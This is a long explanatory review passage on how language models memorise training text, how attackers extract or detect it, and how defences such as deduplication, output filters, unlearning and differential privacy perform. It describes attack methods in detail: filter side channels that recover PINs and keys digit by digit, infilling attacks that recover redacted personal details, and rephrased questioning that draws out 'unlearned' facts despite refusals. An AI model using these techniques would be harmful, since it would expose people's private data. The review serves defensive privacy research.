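*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), a reply published in September, argues that this measure is invalid because a phrase such as "two cups on the table" can match by chance. Five words are far fewer than the usual minimum of 50 tokens. Cooper also co-wrote the studies of 200 books and of commercial models.

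The prompts may also have revealed some of the text the models were meant to recall. Each summary was about half as long as the original passage and kept its names, events, order and some of its wording. The researchers discarded matching runs of five words that also appeared in the summary, but a capable model can build a longer match from words scattered across the summary. Cooper says the researchers should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended, to show how much coverage arises without memorisation.

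Some results suggest that it could be substantial. In 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, coverage was between 20% and 51%, but no reply contained more than 20 consecutive words from the passage it was supposed to expand. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning GPT-4o on synthetic stories raised coverage from 6.3% to 19.4%, while the longest exact passage stayed at 18 words.

Cooper also objects to the suggestion that such output could replace a purchased book. The matches are scattered among other text, and a user would need a copy of the book to write the prompts and put the pieces in order. The paper did not report its costs, which Cooper estimates at about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone.

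The reply accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction and that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text. Earlier work had recovered parts of *New York Times* articles by fine-tuning ChatGPT. The dispute is mainly about how much of a book the coverage figure shows a model has memorised, and what that implies for copyright.

A version of the paper by Liu and colleagues includes the breakdown by length of match that was missing according to the reply. In the tests on authors outside the fine-tuning data, average coverage was 48.5%, but 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words. Runs of at least 50 words made up 5.6% of the covered words, or less than 3% of the text of an average book. With GPT-4o, these longer runs covered much more of some books, including 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*.

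That version also reports two controls, which compare the test books with unrelated books and with the replies generated for them. These controls can estimate how often stock phrases match by chance, but they answer only part of the objection because they cannot detect words supplied by a summary of the right book. The long runs are still good evidence that fine-tuning can revive recall of some books, but the 85–90% figure probably overstates how much the models had memorised.

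Liu and colleagues also argue that the models were trained on complete pirated copies, because 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or Library Genesis, both pirated collections. They searched two large collections of web text for the longest recovered passages. About 90% of those over 150 words had no exact match there, but only about 13% were still missing when they ignored capitalisation and punctuation. The models could therefore have learned most of these long passages from the open web.

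### Personal data

None of these book studies measured leaks of personal data, though leaking one phone number can do more harm than leaking a chapter. About 1 in 38 of the memorised passages recovered from GPT-2 contained private individuals' contact details, but the researchers had selected passages that looked memorised, so such details would have appeared far less often in ordinary use.

Several later experiments fine-tuned models on the Enron emails, then prompted them with the text before an email address or phone number. The results vary widely. The small Llama model that Al Sahili and colleagues tested completed about a third of the phone numbers from emails it had seen once in fine-tuning. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, an ordinary language model with 1.1 billion parameters was tested on 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers. It had at least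 an even chance of producing the correct answer within 10,000 tries for 213 of the addresses but only 5 of the phone numbers. The Llama model may have done better because it had already seen the emails in pretraining. Because both models were deliberately fine-tuned on the emails, neither study shows how often a released model would reveal personal data from its pretraining.

The recovery of famous books is a poor guide to this risk. Ahmed and colleagues chose books that another model had memorised, and readers have copied and quoted many of those books for decades. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of ratings on Goodreads, a site for readers, and its coverage, though the exact figure is uncertain because their measure is loose. A patient's letter that appeared once in pretraining has not been repeated in this way. Hayes and colleagues found that, after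 a single pass through the data, most of the texts their attack rated most likely to be members were practically impossible to extract.

Private information can also be repeated, however. An email signature may appear under hundreds of messages, and a leaked list of addresses may be copied from site to site. A phone number is also much shorter than the passages in the book studies. If a model gave each correct token a probability of one half, it would produce a five-token phone number about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), but a 50-token passage less than once in 10¹⁴ tries (0.5⁵⁰). The attacker would struggle to recognise the correct phone number, though, because the wrong ones look just like it. Fifty tokens of a novel are easy to check against a published copy, but a private number may have no public copy.

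### Diffusion language models

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with text that has some or all of its tokens hidden and fills them in over several steps, in any order, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap.

The number of steps a diffusion language model takes to fill in text affects how much training text it leaks. Suppose the training text had the name Anna Bell in a gap, and the model assigns equal probability to Anna Bell and Mark Reed. If it fills in both words in one step, it samples them independently and may produce "Anna Reed". The chance of the correct name is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If it fills in the first name first, it has a 50% chance of producing "Anna", and "Bell" is then certain, so the chance of the correct name is 50%. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* proves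 a general version of this result for tokens filled in a fixed order, assuming that more correct context never makes the right answer less likely.

The same study trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model on the same data, each with 1.1 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned both on the Enron emails for one pass. The ordinary model could produce 213 email addresses and 5 phone numbers. Under the same test, the diffusion model could produce 16 addresses and no phone numbers when it filled in one token per step, and neither when it filled in every token at once.

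These prompts contained only the text before the missing detail. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, argue that such prompts understate the risk, because an attacker may have a document in which only the personal details are blacked out, such as a court filing. They fine-tuned two diffusion models and an ordinary language model, Llama 2 7B, on 10,000 Enron messages for five passes. The diffusion models recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many details when given the text on both sides of the missing detail.

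One of them, LLaDA-8B, recovered 40.5% of the email addresses this way. Llama 2 7B recovered 35.9% from the preceding text alone. It did better than LLaDA when Wang and Asokan generated several candidates and used the text after the gap to choose between them. Diffusion models' apparent safety in the earlier comparison therefore depends partly on what the attacker already has. Training LLaDA and the other diffusion model, Dream-7B, on further examples did not eliminate what they had memorised.

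## What do cleaner data, output filters and unlearning achieve?

A developer can try to prevent these leaks before training, during training, when the model replies, or after the model is finished. Most defences in common use have no mathematical guarantee, so the evidence for them comes from testing them against attacks. A defence that stops one kind of attack may do little against another.

### Removing repeated text

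Repetition makes a text much easier to extract and to detect, so developers usually start by deleting repeats. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 61,000 times in C4, a web collection whose makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. Lee and colleagues built two tools to remove repeats from such collections more thoroughly.

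One tool deletes extra copies of any run of 50 tokens that occurs in more than one document. It sorts the text so that identical passages end up next to each other, which avoids comparing every pair of documents. It removed 7% of the tokens in C4 and 19% in a collection of news articles.

The other tool looks for whole documents that are almost the same, such as travel adverts that differ only in the names of the cities. It breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five tokens and measures how many the two documents share:

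similarity = sequences in both documents / sequences in either document

C4 has 360 million documents, far too many to compare in pairs, so the tool uses random hashing to pick out likely matches. With the settings that Lee and colleagues chose, the chance that it picks out a given pair is:

chance = 1 − (1 − similarity²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance is 99.5% for a similarity of 0.8 and under 2% for 0.6. The tool then compares the two documents token by token and deletes one only if they are more than 80% the same.

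Some obvious copies get through. Suppose a website reprints a 100-word news item and changes five scattered words, where each word is one token. Each change breaks five of the 96 five-token sequences, so the two versions share 71 of 121 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.59. The tool has about a 1% chance of comparing them. The exact-match tool also misses the copy if the changes leave no run of 50 words intact.

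Even so, removing duplicates greatly reduced copying in one experiment. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 before and after this cleaning, and had each generate 100,000 passages without a prompt. When the model had made one pass through the original data, 1.9% of its generated tokens belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. This fell to 0.19% with near-identical documents removed and 0.14% with exact repeats removed. The models trained on cleaned data predicted new text at least as well overall, and training on a smaller dataset takes less compute. However, authors' names and credits often repeat across pages, so the tools may delete the credit and leave the text.

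In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated a million passages with each of two of these models and counted the distinct 400-character stretches of training text in the output. Deduplication reduced the count from about 1.4 million to 68,000. They found that the drop was so steep because, on average, models produced a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that occurred once.

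Deduplication did much less to stop an attacker from recognising the copied passages that remained. Comparison with a reference model distinguished copied passages from invented ones with an AUC of 0.88 before deduplication and 0.87 after. The AUC for the zlib score fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The models trained on the original and deduplicated data reproduced different passages, and Kandpal and colleagues suspect that the few copied after deduplication were unusual and therefore easy to recognise.

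Deduplication can at best make a repeated text as hard to detect with an ordinary membership test as a text that appeared once, so it doesn't help protect a patient's letter that was never repeated. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the test detected 79% of papers inserted eight times and 6% of those inserted once.

Deduplication can also create a leak, as Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. Some developers delete every copy of a repeated item instead of keeping one. An attacker who can add text to the training data could then plant a copy of the letter they are testing for, altered in a way that the deduplication program still treats as a duplicate. If the finished model shows no trace of the planted copy, the program probably deleted it because the original was also in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues worked mainly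 with images but extended the attack to language models.

### Removing personal details

A developer can also run a program that finds names, addresses and phone numbers and replaces them with placeholders such as "[NAME]". If the program replaces every copy of a phone number, the model cannot memorise it.

It is hard to find everything that identifies a person. Email addresses and phone numbers follow patterns, but the patient's colleagues might recognise her from "Tuesdays are hard since I started at the bakery", even though nothing in it looks like personal data. Removing details also does little against membership inference, because the model still trains on the rest of the letter. An attacker who has the letter can insert the same placeholders before testing whether the model trained on it.

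Some records are too sensitive for partial cleaning. Lee and colleagues argue that developers should never train on bank passwords or medical records.

### Stopping early

Developers who fine-tune on private records can reduce memorisation with ordinary training choices. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on student essays, invented job applications and medical cases, and tracked how well membership scores distinguished personal details in the training data from those in unseen records. Memorisation grew with higher learning rates and smaller datasets. It kept rising after the models had stopped improving on unseen text, and levelled off after about ten times as many passes over the training data as the models needed to reach their best performance on that text.

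Stopping training when the loss on unseen text is lowest therefore removes much of the leak without reducing quality. But that loss is an average, and rare details have little influence on it. In one test, 20 of 2,000 training examples asked for an applicant's favourite number, a random figure that the model could only memorise. The model memorised these numbers far more thoroughly than when it trained on the 20 examples alone, because the other 1,980 kept the average loss improving for several more passes, and each pass repeated the 20 numbers.

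### Leaving tokens out, or rewording the text

Goldfish loss, a method from 2024, leaves a fixed share of tokens, such as one in four, out of the training loss. The model reads those tokens but is never trained to predict them. A pseudorandom rule based on the preceding words chooses which tokens to leave out, so it chooses the same ones in another copy of the passage.

To reproduce the passage later, the model has to guess the missing tokens. If 12 of a passage's 50 tokens were left out and the model has an even chance of guessing each one, it has a 1 in 4,096 chance (0.5¹²) of completing the passage, even if it has memorised all the others perfectly. The drawback is that the model learns from fewer tokens in each pass through the data.

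Goldfish loss is designed to prevent long exact copies, and there is less reason to expect it to prevent membership inference. The model still trains on three-quarters of the tokens, so its loss on the passage still falls. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared their own method with about a dozen alternatives, including Goldfish loss, and almost all of the alternatives left memorisation of personal details close to that of an undefended model. A phone number may be only five tokens long, so Goldfish loss might leave out only one of them, or none.

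SOFT, a 2025 defence against membership inference on fine-tuned models, finds the fine-tuning texts most exposed to the attack and replaces them with paraphrases. An attacker who tests the original wording is then testing a text the model was not fine-tuned on. Even small changes in wording can matter a great deal, since Duan and colleagues found that changing a single token hid most training texts from an attack based on a reference model.

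However, a paraphrase keeps the facts, so it offers little protection against an attacker who asks about them, as in the Pop Quiz attack. If SOFT rewrote the letter as "Since I began work at the bakery, Tuesdays have been difficult", the model could still learn where the patient works. Paraphrases can also lose details that the model needs, so replacing more texts increases the risk to quality.

### Penalising what other records cannot explain

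TRAP, the method that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose, builds a reference model into the training. The developer splits the records at random into two halves and trains the reference on one half. The final model then trains on the other half with this loss for each token:

loss = −log p(token) + w × max(0, log p(token) − log p_ref(token) − ε)

Here p is a token's probability under the model being trained, p_ref is its probability under the reference, w sets the strength of the penalty and ε is a threshold, usually zero. The penalty applies only when the model assigns a token a higher probability than the reference does.

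Both models learn to predict "appointment" in the patient's letter, because patients in both halves of the data write about appointments, so the penalty hardly affects that word. Only one half contains the letter about the bakery, so the reference model, trained on the other half, gives "bakery" a probability of perhaps 0.002. Once the model trained on the letter gives the word a higher probability than that, a penalty with w = 1 exactly cancels the ordinary training pressure to raise it further, and a larger w pushes it back down. The developer does not need to mark which words are private.

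The undefended model memorised nearly all of the 20 random favourite numbers. TRAP brought the model's worst membership score close to that of an untrained model and raised the loss on unseen text by only a few thousandths. Differentially private training protected the numbers about as well only at settings that raised the loss several-fold. On the student essays, TRAP worked best when combined with LoRA.

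The comparison uses four scores of the kind that membership tests use, one of which ranks the true detail among decoys. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not try to make the models write out the details, although a model that assigns the right phone number no higher probability than a decoy should rarely produce it. Two of the three main tests used only 20 memorised details each, so small differences between defences mean little. The study also did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence by training similar models. Another drawback of the defence is that the released model learns from only half the records.

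### Hiding probabilities and refusing requests

A company that keeps the weights private can stop returning token probabilities, so that attackers can't directly compute a loss, a Min-K% score or a reference ratio. Attackers can still estimate similar quantities by sampling many replies, as SimMIA does. In-context probing also lost little accuracy when it had only text. Hiding probabilities therefore mainly makes attacks slower and more expensive. It does not prevent extraction, which needs only the text of the replies, and it is useless for a model that anyone can download.

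Developers also train chat models to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages or private details. But the memorised text may remain in the model. Ahmed and colleagues recovered nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from a model that had at first refused to continue it.

### Blocking exact copies

A filter can check the output itself. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built one that works while the model writes:

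1. The developer first stores sequences of ten tokens from the training data in a Bloom filter, a compact table that can report whether it contains an item. It never misses a stored sequence, but it occasionally reports one that it does not contain.
2. Each time the model chooses a token, the program checks whether the last ten tokens form a stored sequence.
3. If they do, the program rules out that token and the model chooses another.

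For the 800-gigabyte Pile, a table of all ten-token sequences takes about 40 gigabytes. Ippolito and colleagues reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes by keeping only repeated sequences, which are the most likely to be memorised. The smaller table does not protect a letter that appeared only once in the training data. The researchers report no loss in the model's performance on other tasks.

If the table contains every sequence, the filter prevents the model from copying ten consecutive tokens, but the model can still produce near-copies. When the filter blocked a token, models sometimes swapped "and" for "&", misspelt a word or changed the spacing, then continued the memorised text. In tests without a filter, Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as much memorised text when they counted near-copies as well as exact copies. They caution that their similarity measure probably includes some false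 matches.

GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. The filter stopped Copilot from completing a famous function from the video game *Quake*. But when the prompt used French variable names, Copilot wrote out the same function with French names. A stricter filter could catch this, but nobody can list every way to restyle a text, and a filter that blocks loose matches will also block ordinary phrases.

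Debenedetti and colleagues identified a further problem: the filter's decisions reveal what is in the training data. An attacker can get the model to repeat a text and see whether the filter blocks it. If the filter blocks it, the text was probably in the data. This replaces a weak statistical test with something close to a yes-or-no answer. Debenedetti and colleagues described the result as near-perfect membership inference and used it to work out when Copilot's training data ended. For a widely quoted passage, a block still does not reveal which copy the developer used.

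The same weakness can expose secrets that the model never memorised. Suppose a filter blocks any ten-token sequence from the training data, each digit is one token, and an attacker knows the nine tokens before a four-digit PIN. The attacker can try all ten digits in the first position, see which one the filter blocks, and then do the same for each remaining digit. This takes at most 40 attempts, compared with up to 10,000 for guessing the whole PIN at once. Debenedetti and colleagues exploited a filter of this kind to recover private cryptographic keys from the training data of a public language model.

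### Making a trained model forget

Sometimes the problem appears only after training, for example when a patient asks the clinic to delete her letter. The clinic could train a new model without it, but for a large model that would be extremely expensive. Unlearning is meant to make the existing model behave as if the letter had never been in the data.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training by raising the model's loss on the unwanted text. If taken too far, it damages the model's other abilities. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes the unwanted answers less likely, but measures the change against the original model, which makes training more stable. A variant called AltPO also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. Representation misdirection (RMU) disturbs the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted material and is designed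 to preserve that activity for everything else.

Researchers often test unlearning with TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They fine-tune a model on all the authors, make it unlearn a few, and compare it with a model that never trained on those few. The main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models. A score near 1 means the test found hardly any difference, but with only 40 questions, the test can miss a fairly large difference.

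### What the 84.3% figure measures

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether persistent questioning can still draw out forgotten information from models that score well on TOFU. They applied four unlearning methods to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and asked it about two authors it was supposed to have forgotten. Another language model wrote the prompts in eight styles and revised those that failed to extract the information. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it contained, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

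| Method | Forget quality | Responses counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | | 87.5% |

The widely reported figure of 84.3% is therefore the average for the worst of the four methods, taken across 40 questions in each of the eight styles. By this measure, unlearning barely reduced the leaks.

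But the measure is unreliable. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and disagreed with the automated classification of three. In one, the model said that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. The response scored 0.739 and counted as a leak, presumably because the rest of the sentence matched. In another, the RMU model described a novelist as an expert on computer programming, and this also counted as a leak. Gupta and colleagues note that the scores correlate closely with a standard measure of shared wording, but that measure can be wrong in the same way.

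Gupta and colleagues do not report what share of responses would count as leaks from a matched model that had never trained on the two authors, which would have shown how much this matters. Such a model could guess some answers, including the paper's main example, that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Revising failed prompts also gives a wrong answer several chances to score above 0.2. The true recovery rate could be well below 84.3%.

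Some of the recovery is clearly real, because it includes a detail that no one would guess from the person's name. One model that had supposedly unlearned Al-Kuwaiti reproduced, almost word for word, the training data's statement that he had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize.

Translated questions produced far fewer leaks, at 2.95%, but this is weak evidence that translation is safe. Gupta and colleagues used ordinary questions in that test and counted leaks by shared wording alone. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also reports that forgetting can weaken substantially when the question is in a different language or script from the unlearning data.

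### Hidden or removed?

Stronger evidence comes from details that are hard to guess. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about people's postcodes with nonsense and scored perfectly on forgetting. The researchers still recovered 97% of the postcodes from the model's scores for possible next tokens.

Anthropic found a similar pattern for knowledge about hacking, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of the 23 unlearned models it tested scored barely above chance on multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, 14 of the models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. In a few models, restoring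 several dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought back some of the suppressed answers.

Even ordinary forgetting can leave traces. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports on a model that learned one fact after another until it could no longer state some of the earlier ones. Those facts kept about 69% of the log-probability gain they had received in training. A membership test could detect such a trace even if no question got the model to state the fact.

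Unlearning can also go too far. If a model assigns a much lower probability to the patient's letter than to similar letters it was not trained on, the gap is a sign that someone asked for the letter's removal. Gupta and colleagues measured this with a score based on membership inference, where zero is ideal and a deviation in either direction counts as a leak. The score was 4 for SimNPO, 29 for NPO and −30 for RMU.

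Another way to check for hidden knowledge is to train the unlearned model a little further. If researchers retrain it on the forgotten facts themselves, correct answers don't prove that it had kept them, because it may have learned them again. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger avoided this problem in 2024 by retraining models on some of the forgotten facts and asking about others that could not be inferred from them. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* concludes that current methods are more like training a model to refuse than like removing information. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, also reversed unlearning by training on a small amount of loosely related text.

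Deeb and Roger, however, later found duplicate names in their dataset of invented birthdays, and after they fixed the error, retraining no longer recovered any birthdays. In a correction to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, they suggest that invented facts added by fine-tuning may be an unreliable way to study unlearning. TOFU consists of such facts. Unlearning may work better on a few details from recent fine-tuning than on knowledge a model picked up from many sources in pretraining, though the recovered postcodes show that private details are not always easy to erase.

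The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed test for whether unlearning has removed information from a model or only suppressed it. A model may also infer a deleted fact from related facts it retains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that such knowledge could substantially weaken unlearning even when the target fact seemed to be gone.

Some newer methods are meant to make deletion easier. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a model that looks up facts in an external store, so a developer can delete an entry without changing the weights. The model passed TOFU's test for forgetting and kept its other abilities, but this approach covers only what the developer put in the store. A University of Maryland team uses saved earlier versions of a model to estimate what the unwanted data changed, then subtracts that change from the final version. TRAILS's *UMD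 Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory* reports success on standard benchmarks that use fictional biographies and copyrighted books. Other unlearned models have passed this kind of test while keeping the information.

### Which attack each defence addresses

| Defence | Extraction | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Cuts copied output roughly 10- to 20-fold | Helps only texts that were repeated |
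| Removing personal details | Protects the details it finds | Little effect |
| Goldfish loss | Interrupts long exact copies | Probably little effect |
| SOFT | Changes the wording but keeps the facts | Its main purpose |
| TRAP | Probably helps, but the main tests did not measure it | Large reduction for details in fine-tuning data |
| Hiding probabilities | Little effect | Makes attacks slower and somewhat weaker |
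| Refusal training | Takes more effort to get around | Little effect |
| Exact-match filter | Stops exact copies but allows near-copies | Can make the attack much easier |
| Unlearning | Often hides facts without removing them | Varies, and can leave a new trace |

A company that trains on the open web gains most from deduplication, because repeated passages cause much of its model's copying and removing duplicates barely lowers the model's quality. Deduplication does almost nothing for a clinic with a few thousand letters that each occur once. TRAP and the removal of personal details suit the clinic better because they also work on text that was never repeated. If the clinic adds an exact-match filter to stop its model from quoting letters, the filter may let anyone who already has a letter easily confirm that the patient was treated there.

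## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

Unlike filters, unlearning and TRAP, differential privacy guarantees a mathematical limit on how much one unit of training data, such as one letter, can change the outcome of training. The limit applies to every possible attack, including those nobody has invented yet.

The definition concerns training procedures that involve chance, so that the same data could produce many different models. Take two collections of letters that are identical except that only one contains the patient's letter. A procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of collections and every set S of possible models:

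P(model is in S, trained with the letter) ≤ e^ε × P(model is in S, trained without it) + δ

The inequality, in which e is about 2.718, must also hold with the two collections swapped. If ε and δ are both 0, the letter has no effect. A larger ε allows a larger effect, and δ is a tiny allowance for outcomes that break the limit.

### A ceiling for every attack

A membership inference attack answers "member" for some of the models that training could produce and "non-member" for the rest. Let S be the set of models for which it answers "member" when given the patient's letter. The probability on the left of the inequality is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate. Therefore:

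true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 2, a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, an attacker can identify at most 7.39 × 1%, or about 7.4%, of members. This limit holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and a copy of every other letter in the training data. If 1 candidate in 500 were a member, at most 1.5% of the attacker's flags would be correct.

| ε | e^ε | Ceiling at 1% false positives | Ceiling at 0.1% |
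|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

Applying the definition to the "non-member" answers as well gives an upper bound on the AUC of e^ε / (1 + e^ε) when δ is negligible. At ε = 2 the bound is 0.88, far above what most attacks on ordinary pretrained models achieve. Real attacks may fall well short of this bound.

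By the same reasoning, differential privacy limits reconstruction. Suppose the letter contains a random four-digit PIN. If the model never trained on the letter, an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN in one try. At ε = 2, training on the letter can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in 10,000. Similarly, if models trained without the letter give "bakery" an average probability of 0.002, models trained with the letter can give the word an average probability of at most about 0.015.

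The guarantee covers the finished weights. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that publishing or querying the model cannot weaken the protection, because any later use of the weights is only further processing of a protected result. The paper also objects that a company that shows users only the model's replies still accepts the drawbacks of protecting against attackers who hold the weights.

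Differential privacy does not hide what everyone else's data reveal. If hundreds of other letters show that the clinic treats one infection, the model can learn this whether or not it trains on the patient's letter.

### Sample, clip, add noise, keep count

Developers usually meet the definition with DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, describe the main steps, which the training program repeats for every update:

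1. Sample. The program puts each training example into the next batch with a small, fixed probability. An attacker cannot know which updates used the letter, and this uncertainty strengthens the guarantee.
2. Clip. For each example, the program computes a separate gradient, the change in the weights that would reduce the loss on that example fastest. If the gradient is longer than a chosen limit C, the program shrinks it to length C.
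3. Add noise. The program adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier. The program divides the result by the batch size and uses it to update the weights.
4. Account. A separate calculation tracks the privacy cost of all the updates so far and converts it into a final ε and δ.

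Suppose C is 1 and the bakery letter, being unusual, has a gradient of length 5. Clipping shortens the gradient to 1, so the letter can shift the total no more than a routine appointment request could. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether the letter contributed at all.

The amount of noise in the total gradient does not grow with the batch, but the signal that many examples share does, so larger batches reduce the noise's relative effect. In *VaultGemma*, a post about a model that Google trained this way, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise developers to use a much smaller model and much larger batches than they would for ordinary training. Large batches take a lot of computing power, as does calculating a separate gradient for every example. Training for longer does not simply make up for the noise, because each further update adds to ε.

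### Sequence, document or person

A value of ε means little unless the reader knows what unit the guarantee protects. The unit can be a fixed-length sequence of tokens, a document, or everything one person wrote.

Suppose the clinic trains with ε = 2 per letter, and the patient sent five letters that all mention the bakery. Removing one letter can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e². Removing all five can change it by a factor of up to (e²)⁵ = e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so ε is 10 for the five letters together. The upper limit on the true-positive rate at 1% false positives is then 22,000%, which rules out nothing because a rate can't exceed 100%. The same arithmetic applies to five copies of one letter. The real leak may be much smaller, but we can't conclude that from the guarantee.

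The clinic could avoid this by treating all of a patient's letters as one unit and clipping their combined gradient. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting whole users when the data clearly belong to particular users. The clinic knows who sent each letter, but web pages rarely come with a record of whose data they contain, and one person's phone number may appear on dozens of sites under other people's names. Even in the clinic, protecting everything the patient wrote would not cover a letter in which her sister mentions the bakery. Deduplication helps by removing the extra copies it finds.

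### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google pretrained from scratch with DP-SGD. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 updates, with batches averaging about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens. Google used the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles as it had for its Gemma 2 models.

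Google first cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together into single sequences. Repeated sequences count as separate units, and the mixture could include a document up to seven times, although the number was below three for most sources. For a short document included seven times, the calculation above gives an ε of 14.

The developers ran the standard extraction test for memorisation on about a million training passages, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes. The model reproduced none of the suffixes, either exactly or with up to 10% of the tokens changed. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some of its training text.

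Privacy came at a high price in ability, as the benchmark scores show.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |

Some of the difference from Gemma 3 is due to Gemma 3's newer training recipe rather than to privacy. General knowledge suffered most, probably because many facts appear in only a few sequences and DP-SGD limits what the model can learn from each one. Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. That is probably how the model behaves, but the formal limit is looser, since at ε = 2 a single sequence could still make an answer 7.4 times as likely.

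*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tests how accurately several models write encyclopedia articles on given topics. Another language model split each article into claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia page. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on the same mixture without differential privacy but which has about twice as many parameters. VaultGemma had probably trained on the Wikipedia pages, but it scored about the same as GPT-2 (39.1%), whose training data were older than the pages.

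VaultGemma was the largest open model pretrained with differential privacy when Google released it in September 2025. In a June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used it as the example of differential privacy at production scale. No one seems to have published a larger one since, although a company may have trained one without announcing it.

### Recovering repeated text from VaultGemma

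Most passages in a random sample of a million occur once or a few times, and even ordinary models seldom reproduce such text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, ran the same extraction test on repeated text, where the guarantee is weakest. They used 14,460 passages of 100 tokens, each of which occurs at least five times in the Pile.

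| Model | Exact match, one greedy reply | Exact match, best of five sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | Not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These results are consistent with Google's. The guarantee applies to one sequence at a time, and for text that occurs five times its limit is too loose to rule out extraction. A passage that is common in the Pile may also occur hundreds of times on the wider web. DP-SGD restricts what the model learns from each copy, but these small contributions add up across copies.

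It is less clear how far the matches show memorisation. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm that it contained the passages or count the copies. They also did not run the test on similar text that the model had certainly not seen. GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile, completed about 6% of another sample from it, so predictable or widely copied text may account for part of VaultGemma's score. Comparing that score with one on matched unseen text would show how much of the 7.6% remains after allowing for this.

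Some of it is surely memorisation. In one case, VaultGemma completed the second half of a hash, a random-looking string that no model could work out from general knowledge of language. The hash was public, so the example shows that memorisation is possible under the guarantee, but not that a secret leaked.

VaultGemma's lower rate is also hard to attribute to differential privacy alone. Gemma 2 2B is larger, and larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data.

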